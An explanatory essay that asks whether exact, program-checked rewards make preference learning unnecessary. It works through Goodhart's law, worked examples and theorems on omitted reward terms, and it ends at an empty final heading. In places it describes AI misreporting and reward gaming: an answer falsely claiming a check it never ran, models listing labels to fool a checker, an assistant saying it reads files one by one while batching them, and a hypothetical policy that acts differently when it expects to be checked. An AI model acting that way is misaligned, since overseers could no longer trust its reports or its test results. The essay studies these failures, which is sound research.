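# Whether a perfectly accurate task reward makes preference learning unnecessary

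## The claim, and what an exact reward does and does not score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, to train the model to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. For some years the score, or reward, came mostly from human judgements. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. More recently, developers have turned to programs that check the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution to a mathematical problem or by running code against tests.

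Preference learning, in the narrow sense used here, means training on people's or a model's comparisons of answers. Some people conclude that it is unnecessary where a program can score a task without error. Others reply that such a program scores only the task, while people also want honest answers, or code that a colleague can maintain. Heavy optimisation of the task alone may damage these other qualities.

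### Two sources of reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y, and it generates an answer by sampling from that distribution. In each training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a reward function scores each answer, and an update shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training optimizes only the average reward over prompts and sampled answers, unless a developer adds another objective.

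In the older arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Turning picks into scores takes some assumption about how people pick. The standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, supposes that every answer has a single number r attached to it, and that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two such numbers:

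P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The reward model that supplies r is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of the next word. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher.

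In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building and training language models, Roitman (2026) notes that real preferences often violate the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive and that one number captures them. Reward models also learn crude patterns and tend to score longer answers higher, regardless of quality.

The newer arrangement got its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training language models. They kept the RLHF objective and swapped the reward model for a function v that checks the answer:

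maximise the average of v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where v = α for a correct answer and 0 otherwise

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, the model before this stage, by averaging log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert and colleagues set α to 10. For school mathematics, their function v extracted the last number in the answer and compared it with the solution. For instructions with a checkable constraint, they wrote one small function per type of constraint. The whole set contained roughly 30,000 prompts.

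A reward is "verifiable" if a program computes it. An exact reward meets a stronger condition: its score always correctly indicates whether the policy did the stated task.

### Why a computed reward appeals

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is a well-known study of the trouble with learned rewards. It measures what happens to the true score as training pushes up a learned one. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

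The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score under optimisation went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and past that point more training makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher, but any positive b leaves a peak somewhere. A KL penalty did not help much either. The gold score depended on how far the policy had travelled, and the penalty worked like stopping early, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

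These were GPT-3-era models in one environment, with a model standing in for people, so the exact curves should not be applied to current systems. People mostly remember the curves' shape, which has become the standard picture of over-optimisation, in which further gains on a proxy (the quantity that training optimises in place of everything wanted) leave people with less of what they really want. It is also a textbook case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it, and which has four variants.

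An exact reward seems to avoid this problem. It doesn't use a small model to imitate a larger judge, so training has no imitation errors to exploit. This is roughly why the Chinese company DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of the reasoning training of its R1 models. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found that adding a reward model's scores to the program's verdict made performance on school mathematics worse than using the verdict alone, and made average scores across their other evaluations noisier. They advised leaving the reward model's scores out.

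Gao and colleagues also mention a second gap, between the labels and what people actually intend. Their experiment could not capture this gap because it defined the gold model as the truth. A program that checks a task without error similarly closes the gap between learned score and label, but it doesn't show whether the labels match what people intend.

### The claim at its strongest

Roitman credits RLVR with the "absence of reward model error" and names only one remaining failure, which is that incorrect solutions can pass the check. On this account, nothing would be left to go wrong if the checker never passed an incorrect solution. The argument against preference learning is then that people compared answers only because no program could judge them. The reward model trained on those comparisons had errors, which optimisation exploited. Where a program judges without error, going back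 to comparisons would only reintroduce such errors.

Roitman does not conclude that a perfectly accurate task reward makes preference learning unnecessary. In the same book's overview of methods, Roitman recommends RLVR for mathematics and code, RLHF for chat assistants, and another preference method for style and safety. The strong claim is therefore an extrapolation, though an easy one to make from a list with only one failure mode.

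A second recent textbook, Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which covers training runs on one or a few GPUs, states the condition that the extrapolation needs. Verma writes that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". Verma also warns that a verifiable reward is not necessarily safe, and rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematical answers, low to medium for code with tests, and high for a search agent's behavior.

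One of Verma's own search agents was rewarded only for word overlap between its answer and a reference answer, which a program can compute without noise. The agent made too many tool calls and its training collapsed, because the reward had a gap. It did not penalize calls or check whether the answer rested on what the search had found. This failure supports the condition more than it refutes the claim, because word overlap is itself only a rough measure of whether an answer is correct.

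The "low" that Verma gives mathematics holds if the goal is the right final answer, as it is on a benchmark. But a student who wants to understand how the answer is reached has a different goal, and so does an engineer who has to decide how far to rely on it.

### Eight answers to one problem

According to Roitman, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the dominant algorithm for this kind of training. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean score from each to get that answer's advantage. The next update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

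Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a mathematical problem, and five have the right result. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625.

| Answer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear derivation, says which step is least certain | right | 1 | +0.375 |
| Clear derivation, no comment | right | 1 | +0.375 |
| Two mistakes that cancel out | right | 1 | +0.375 |
| Notes that no reader could follow | right | 1 | +0.375 |
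| Claims a numerical check that never took place | right | 1 | +0.375 |
| Confident derivation with a slip | wrong | 0 | −0.625 |
| Same slip, with a warning that the result looks odd | wrong | 0 | −0.625 |
| Admits that it cannot solve the problem | none | 0 | −0.625 |

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.484, which turns the two values into about +0.77 and −1.29 but keeps all the ties. The answer that falsely claims a check is pushed up as much as the candid derivation, and the one that admits failure is pushed down as much as the confident mistake, even though all eight scores are correct. If the policy improves until all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero, and the problem no longer gives any training signal, including about which answer a reader would prefer.

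*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how well a checker that scores only outcomes can rank faithful explanations above unfaithful ones, in a setting where the true quality of each explanation can be computed. The checker picked the wrong one 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

Scoring all correct answers equally does not by itself make them worse. The RLVR objective with its KL penalty has a known optimum, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(v/β). The probability of every correct answer therefore grows by the same factor, and the ratio between any two stays the same. If one in five correct answers falsely claimed that something had been checked before training, one in five still does afterward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly describes RLVR as a filter that changes the total probability of accepted answers but not their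 relative proportions. Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly, since it works from finite samples and an update aimed at one answer also affects others. But the formula does show that an opponent of the claim must prove more than that the reward omits something.

### The objection in four steps

The opposing argument runs as follows.

1. The score is exact about the task.
2. The task is less than everything people want from the result or from the policy's conduct. What falls outside it are unstated requirements.
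3. Optimising the task lowers the rest.
4. Only preference learning repairs this.

Step 1 accepts the defenders' premise that the reward is exact, though much of what goes wrong in RLVR happens when it is not. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write R = 1 when the checker accepts an answer and c = 1 when the answer is correct, and they call an answer with R = 1 and c = 0 a hack. An exact reward has R = c for every answer, so it admits no hacks in this sense. A third label, w, is 1 when the answer is what people want in every respect. A checker is faulty if R ≠ c for some answers, and a task is incomplete if R = c for every answer but c ≠ w for some.

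*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a faulty checker. Models that had to find the rule behind labelled examples listed the labels instead, and the checker accepted the lists. Training with a stricter checker, which renames the objects so that a bare list fails, removed this behaviour. The case therefore shows a flaw in the original checker and isn't evidence against exact rewards.

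The claim needs a reward that is both exact and complete, but whether a reward is exact depends on how one states the task. Code that passes its tests but breaks on other inputs has completed the task "pass these tests" and failed the task "write this function". A defender of the claim can therefore keep the reward exact by defining the task more narrowly, but that leaves more outside the task. Broadening the task to include candour or readable code makes the reward inexact, because programs cannot yet check those things without error.

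Step 2 is easy to accept for anything with users, but it is not true of every task. Verma gives the example of drawing a box around an object in a picture, where the check, overlap with the true box, is also the goal. It is hard to think of much else anyone would want from the box.

The optimum worked out above bears on step 3 because it shows that leaving a requirement out of the reward does not by itself make the model worse at meeting it. The first RLVR models give mixed evidence on whether models get worse in practice. Lambert and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through preference tuning. In their 8-billion-parameter version, RLVR raised the school mathematics score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the average over all evaluations from 64.4 to 64.8. The safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5 and a truthfulness score from 56.1 to 55.0, while the win rate on a chat benchmark rose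 by a point. Differences of a point or two could be noise. They also found that average scores usually dropped, sometimes a lot, as the policy moved further from its starting point. This resembles the curve Gao and colleagues found, but without a learned reward. However, a model that drifts far enough in any direction may lose skills, and the experiment does not show whether the drop came from optimizing the reward or from drift alone.

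Step 4 depends on the word "only". Moya and colleagues prove a result about faulty checkers that applies here in part. The complete record of an RLVR run (prompts, answers, verdicts) looks the same regardless of which accepted answers are really correct, so no correction that uses this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. The same reasoning applies to candour, since the record of task scores is identical whether people prize it or detest it. Information about what people want beyond the task has to come from somewhere else. Some of it may already be in the model, which was trained on a great deal of human writing. For the rest, Moya and colleagues propose an audit, in which someone labels a sample of accepted answers as correct or incorrect, one at a time, without comparing any two answers.

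## Goodhart's law when the score contains no error

Most familiar examples of Goodhart's law involve a flawed measure, and a better measure helps. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of picking the best of N sampled answers. With a check that executes the answer, the true score of the chosen answer rose steadily with N, to 0.83. With a learned verifier, the true score peaked at about N = 512 and fell to 0.10 by N = 2,048, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. The paper draws the broad conclusion that reality is the one reward function that "cannot be gamed, only predicted".

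*Grounded Scaling* (2026) limits how far verifier error can shift the average reward. If rewards lie between −C and C, and the verifier's distribution of outcomes has a KL divergence of at most ε from the true one, then the average reward used in training differs from the true average by at most C·√(2ε). With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, that is 0.2. With an exact verifier, ε and the difference are both 0. But both averages use the same reward R, so the bound covers only mistakes about R. Anything that R leaves out could get better or worse without affecting the bound.

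Whether Goodhart's law still applies to an exact reward therefore depends on which mechanism one has in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, picture a regulator who cares about a goal but can't observe it, and who therefore keeps only the options that score above some threshold on a metric. In RLVR the regulator is the developer and the metric is the reward. They distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the statistical relationship between goal and metric:

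- Regressional: selecting for the metric also selects for the difference between metric and goal.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship doesn't hold.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks it.

*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, illustrates all four types with height and basketball skill. According to the announcement, the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-foot person would probably play worse. The tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces. Practising basketball won't make someone taller, and aspiring professionals may lie about their height. Measuring height accurately would stop the lying but would not affect the other three problems.

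### The task score and the remainder

Suppose G = T + U, where G is everything people want, T is an exact task score, and U is the unstated requirements. This is more a definition of U than an assumption, although it needs a common scale on which one unit of T is worth one unit of G.

Manheim and Garrabrant briefly discuss a similar case, in which a goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. They model the goal as a normal variable centred on the metric plus another factor X. They expect a worse regressional effect if X behaves like ordinary noise, and an extremal effect if it doesn't. They do not discuss exact rewards for language models. The definitions and simple models of the four variants below are theirs. The substitution of T and U, and the arithmetic that follows from it, extend their work.

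### Regressional: the noise goes, the remainder stays

The paper models the metric M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A very high M usually reflects both a high G and positive noise, so G is predictably lower than M. If G and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of G when M is 3 is 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it occurs with every inexact metric.

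An exact score has no lucky errors. The gap between score and goal is now U, which is part of the goal rather than the score, so G = T + U. If U is unrelated to T, an answer that scores 3 has an expected G of 3, with no shrinkage. Nobody ends up worse off than before, but something is still lost, because the answer with the highest T is rarely the one with the highest G. If U has the same spread as T, an equally selective judge who could see G directly would get about 4.2 instead of 3.

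The picture changes if U and T are related. Take the simplest case, in which they are jointly normal with mean 0, T has variance 1, U has standard deviation s, and their correlation is ρ. Then

expected U at T = t is ρ · s · t

With s = 1 and a score of t = 3:

| Correlation between T and U | Expected U | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, optimisation has lowered the value of the unstated requirements by 1.5 standard deviations but still left people better off overall. Expected G is (1 + ρs)·t, which falls as t rises only if ρs is below −1. That can't happen when s = 1, because a correlation can't be below −1. If the unstated requirements vary twice as much in value as the task does, so that s = 2, expected G falls whenever the correlation is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.6, a score of 3 gives an expected U of −3.6 and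 an expected G of −0.6.

The claim that training on the task lowers the rest needs only a negative correlation, but the claim that it makes things worse overall needs much stronger evidence. A defender of exact rewards can grant the first claim and still say that the trade was worth making. How convincing that is depends on s. For a puzzle, U hardly varies in value. For medical advice, s may be large, because a confident fabrication can do far more harm than a correct answer does good.

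Many exact rewards are pass/fail, and the same reasoning applies to them with simpler arithmetic. Suppose wrong answers have an average U of 0.5, perhaps because some include an admission of failure, and correct answers have an average U of 0.2. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 100% by making the existing correct answers more likely, average U falls by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and average T rises by 0.4, so G rises by 0.28. G would fall only if correct answers scored more than a full point lower than wrong ones on the unstated requirements.

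A KL penalty doesn't change how much the mean of U shifts per unit increase in the mean of T. The penalised optimum reweights answers by e^(T/β), which, for jointly normal T and U, shifts the mean of T by 1/β and the mean of U by ρs/β. With β = 1/3, the mean score is 3 and the figures match those in the table. A stronger penalty reduces both shifts by the same factor.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a concrete example of U and classifies it as regressional Goodhart. An assistant told to read files one by one can write that it will do so, then either do it or fetch them all in a single batch. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably distinguish the two cases. A reward based only on the text can't distinguish them either, however accurately it scores the text. The paper proposes checking the record of tool calls, which reveals part of U without changing the precision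 of the original score.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law, because it doesn't resemble what the original law was about and any natural definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The objection seems fair for the zero-correlation row of the table, where people only got a good result instead of the best one. It is weaker for the last row, where every gain in T comes with an actual loss in U.

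### Extremal: ordinary work is a poor guide to the top scores

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, someone has fitted a metric to limited data, for instance with a low-degree polynomial, and selection moves to places where the neglected terms matter. In the second, which they call a change in regime, the relationship between metric and goal really is different beyond some point a:

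G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Two examples come from meteorology. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relation between height and wind speed also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, and this change is not a measurement error.

An exact score isn't fitted to a sample, so extreme answers can't expose a mistake in it. But the relation between the score and what people want, G, can still change at high scores. The formula for such a change in regime contains no noise. When M is the exact score T, it gives G = T + x up to a threshold a and G = T + y above it, where x and y are the values of U on the two sides. Suppose a = 5, x = 1 and y = −3. A score of 5 gives G = 6, but a score of 6 gives G = 3, and T has to reach 9 before G returns to 6.

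U can drop like that because the best task scores may come from solutions unlike ordinary ones, such as a proof of ten thousand unexplained steps or a program tuned to the quirks of one processor. T and U are probably correlated among ordinary solutions, since people who get difficult problems right also tend to explain them well. A developer who looks at a sample of such work will find the task score a decent stand-in for overall quality, but the sample doesn't show whether the same holds for unusual solutions.

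A simulation in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how large the difference can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each one twice, once with a measure that underestimated how addictive the recommendations were and once with the true figure. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, while the version that ranked first on the measure had a true score of 986. The measure had a wrong parameter, so this isn't an example of an exact score, but it shows that a high correlation across all versions guarantees little about the one that ranks first.

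A pass/fail reward has no score above "correct", so training can't literally push T to extremes. But training can still take the policy to problems harder than any on which people have observed the link between T and U, and the link might fail there.

More capable optimisers get further into such regions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the bits of information that a proxy carries about the true reward. It proves that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that acts on no information at all. It also proves a companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", that even a proxy with few bits becomes useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A test result that is always right can still carry only one bit, so an accurate proxy isn't necessarily an informative one. But the theorem is about the limit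 of capability, and doesn't show how close any present model is to that limit.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is less pessimistic, classing regressional and extremal effects as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. One way would be to stop optimising in time. Gao and colleagues could find the peak when optimising a learned reward because they had a gold score. A developer with only an exact T would see it rise smoothly before and after the break, so they would need some measure of U to know when to stop.

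### Causal: three ways to reach the same score

The causal variant arises when the regulator acts on the system instead of choosing among existing options. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. They write that this variant "does not require any uncertainty" or any misunderstanding of how the variables relate, so it is the most relevant of the four to a score without error.

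They list three ways a regulator can intervene: setting the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades; acting on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric; or acting on a shared cause of both. An exact reward rules out the first, since the only way to raise the score is to do the task, but it does not rule out problems with shared causes.

Consider the care an author takes. Careful authors get more answers right, and they are also clearer and more candid about doubts, so care produces a correlation between T and U even if neither affects the other. Suppose care accounts for half the variance of each, and separate, independent factors account for the rest. The correlation is then 0.5, as in the first row of the earlier table. An average score of 3 can come about in at least three ways:

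| How the score gets to 3 | Expected U | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| Select high-scoring answers from existing ones | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Improve only the skills specific to the task | 0 | 3 |
| Increase care itself | 3 | 6 |

An exact reward is 3 in every row. A developer who expects G to be 4.5, based on the correlation in human work, will get less than that in the second case and more in the third. The KL-penalised optimum corresponds to the first case, because it only changes the weights of answers that the starting model already gives. Real training also makes the policy produce answers it rarely gave before, and it may follow any mixture of the three routes. A caution from Manheim and Garrabrant applies to the last row. Once the shared cause is at its maximum, only the unrelated factors can still vary, so optimising the metric further does little to improve the goal.

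None of these rows has a negative U. With the causal variant alone, people lose only the extra U that used to come with good task performance. U falls below its starting level only if whatever raises T also lowers U, for example because both use up a limited amount of time or length.

### Adversarial: whether the policy is a party to the deal

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant involves a second party. In one version, an agent knows which metric the regulator will use and arranges for high scores to coincide with what the agent wants. In the other, the regulator brings the problem about by offering an incentive. They call this the cobra effect, after a story from colonial India that may not be true. The British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to kill them and collect it. In the paper's model, the agent's goal after the offer is its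 old goal plus the regulator's metric:

goal after = goal before + M

The agent then raises M by changing something the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant, in this case the number of cobras born.

This bounty could have been scored perfectly, since every animal handed in was a dead cobra and a clerk can count those without error. Accurate scoring would have excluded fakes, but breeders would still have received full payment, because the task was to bring in dead cobras and the requirement to reduce the number of live ones was never stated.

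A policy in training may not resemble the breeders, because the formula needs a "goal before" and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. Nobody offers the model a payment to weigh against other interests. A training step changes its parameters directly, which makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not anything in the model was aiming for a high score. If there is no earlier goal, only M remains, and a search could find the breeding trick by trial and error. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the normal cobra effect as causal Goodhart through metric manipulation. They also describe a non-causal kind, in which the agent's pressure only triggers extremal effects or worsens regressional ones. For a policy without earlier goals, then, the adversarial variant seems to add a new source of pressure but no new mechanism.

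However, pretraining and earlier rounds of tuning leave policies with tendencies that persist across many tasks, such as agreeing with the user, and a sufficiently stable set of tendencies might deserve to be called goals. The important case would be a policy whose behavior depends on whether it predicts that it will be checked. It could do the task flawlessly in every scored run and behave differently in other runs. An exact task score would give it full marks, and so would a score that also included U, if it were computed only on the same runs.

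*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively notes that this variant differs from the others because its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of the regressional and extremal variants are statistical. This makes the definition harder to apply to trained policies, since it is easier to find out whether U fell than whether an agent caused the drop.

### When the goal gains less, and when it turns down

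In the jointly normal case, the sign of 1 + ρs determines whether G rises or falls with the score, and the direction is the same at every score. With other distributions, G rises with the score up to a turning point and then falls.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace this to the tail of the gap, or how common very large gaps are. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the gap, and track the average G of the candidates with the highest M as selection tightens. If G and ξ are both normal, average G keeps rising, although the correlation between G and M among the selected candidates slowly fades. If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, average G rises to a plateau. They call both outcomes weak. If ξ instead follows a power law, which allows far more extreme values, average G rises and then falls sharply, back to the average before any selection.

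The fall occurs because a power-law quantity that exceeds some large value tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the value. A candidate with a low G needs a bigger gap to reach the threshold, so it typically exceeds the threshold by more than a good candidate does. The highest measures among the selected candidates then belong to the worse ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with such a gap. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% can already be counter-productive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

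For an exact score, ξ = T − G = −U. A thick tail in ξ therefore means that some answers do the task but are disastrous in other respects, and that such answers are not very rare. The theorems above also assume that ξ is independent of G, so U must be independent of G too. The covariance of T = G − U with U is then negative, equal to minus the variance of U. The theorems therefore assume a trade-off between the task and everything else. People can use them to work out how bad a given trade-off will get, but not as evidence that one exists.

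El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the gap is not independent of G. The gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is thickest where G is lowest. As selection on M tightens, expected G goes to minus infinity. An audit that compared only averages and variances would not detect the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption throughout and sort the outcomes by what happens as selection on the measure increases without limit:

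| Outcome | Correlation of measure and goal among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | goes to its maximum |
| Benign | fades to zero | goes to its maximum |
| Weak | any | stays below its maximum |
| Strong | any | goes to its minimum |

The labels don't quite match those of the earlier paper. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their power-law case strong because the correlation turns negative. In this table it would count as weak, because G only returns to its starting average.

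For a jointly normal goal and gap, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the expected goal among candidates scoring above a threshold m approaches a fixed multiple of m. For T and U, that multiple is 1 + ρs, which agrees with the condition found above. When the multiple is positive, the outcome is benign because a higher T still brings a higher G on average, although differences in T among the very best answers no longer show much about which ones people would want.

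Their example of the strong form has an exponentially distributed goal with an average of 1, and a power-law gap that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. The expected goal above a high threshold m is then roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible gap and b describes how quickly the tail thins. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 10 leaves an expected goal of about 0.01. With b = 4, a thinner tail, it leaves about 0.001. Thinner tails make the damage worse here but reduce it when the gap and the goal are independent, so the effect of the gap's shape depends on how the gap is related to the goal.

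A pass/fail reward has a real advantage here because it stops at 1, whereas all these limits let the measure grow indefinitely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors give a reward a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. Such a policy very rarely gives an answer with an enormous score. As they note, a bounded reward prevents this. With scores of 0 and 1, a policy that changes one answer in a thousand can raise its average reward by at most 0.001. But U has no such bound. If the changed answer completes the task but also does great harm, the average of G may fall sharply, and the reward creates no pressure toward or away from that harm.

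Some incomplete scores may be safe to optimise whatever the distributions look like. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (reward 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (reward 0, true value 2), even though no sensor has made a mistake. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two of the eight possible cleaning plans form such a pair.

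That safety disappears once the robot may choose at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and nothing on the others. Its average reward and average true value are both 1.2. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day has a lower reward, 1, but a higher true value, 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their answers, so the theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for an exact but incomplete score. It shows only that some change of policy would raise the score and lower the true value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because training may never make that change.

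## When leaving something out of the reward lowers it

Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful change of policy exists, but leave open whether training ever makes it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which every sufficiently thorough optimiser ends up making such a change. In their model, leaving something out of the reward guarantees this only if the things people want compete for the same limited resources.

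### A budget shared by everything people want

In the model, a human (any designer) relies on a robot (any AI system) to change the world. The state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, represents limited resources. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so once C reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

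The human can't write down everything that matters, so the reward they give the robot depends on only J of the L attributes. This reward is accurate about those J attributes and goes up whenever any of them does. The robot gradually changes the world until the reward approaches the highest value the constraint allows. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot does this.

If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor (Theorem 1). Suppose the robot settled with an omitted attribute still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little doesn't reduce the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on it, and it frees some of the budget. The robot can use the freed budget to increase a rewarded attribute, which raises the reward. The reward was therefore not at its maximum, and a robot that optimises completely would not have stopped there.

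The argument holds even if task quality and the omitted attributes have gone together in every sample of work a developer has seen. This is a case of causal Goodhart, since raising the score uses up something the omitted attributes need, and the robot raises the score as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call Theorem 1 unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. Someone who cares little about the omitted attributes could be happy with the trade.

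### A recommendation system with four attributes

The running example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four numbers may total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

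Suppose the floor is zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with varied content, a contented community and little income. The squares of these values already total 100. Suppose also that optimisation raises revenue and engagement together, and lowers content variety and community contentment together.

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
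| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete reward is a good guide until the system reaches the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5). Then the reward climbs from 10 to 14 while utility drops back to where it began, and the last 0.14 of reward lowers utility by almost 1.9. Utility falls so steeply at the end because of the squares. When revenue is near 7, a tiny increase in it uses as much of the budget as a large amount of diversity.

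Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of budget spent on an attribute. In the example, it is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity 0.07, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises total utility. By the third row, the two values have swapped.

### When people end up worse off than before

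Whether utility rises or falls also depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, 1, 1), where most of the budget is unspent and utility is 4, the same reward still leads to a utility of 14.14. That is a large improvement, even though diversity and well-being fall to zero.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or leaves people below u. The condition holds if and only if any incomplete reward can do unlimited harm, meaning that for every u, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that full optimisation takes utility down to u or lower. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows.

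In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth replies that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the floors may not be low in practice. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with 2^x + 2^y at most 20 and floors at zero. If the reward counts only happiness, optimisation ends near (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25, which is a loss for people who began at (3, 3) but a slight gain for people who began at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit, and optimisation can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. This second objection matters for language models because an unreadable solution to a mathematical problem does only minor, bounded harm.

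Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, complete optimisation then leaves people worse off than they started. The condition needs only a ranking of states, whereas the equation G = T + U needed a common scale for the task and everything else. One can also put the condition to users by asking whether they would swap the present model for one with the best attainable accuracy whose explanations nobody can follow. Someone who only wants to check homework answers might swap, but an engineer who has to sign off on a calculation probably would not.

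The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the recommendation example, a state with no well-being and the other three attributes at 5.77 has a utility of 17.3. This is above the starting utility of 16, so Actual Balance fails, but optimising revenue and engagement still lowers utility to 14.14. Neth also notes that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins.

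### Whether a language model has such a budget

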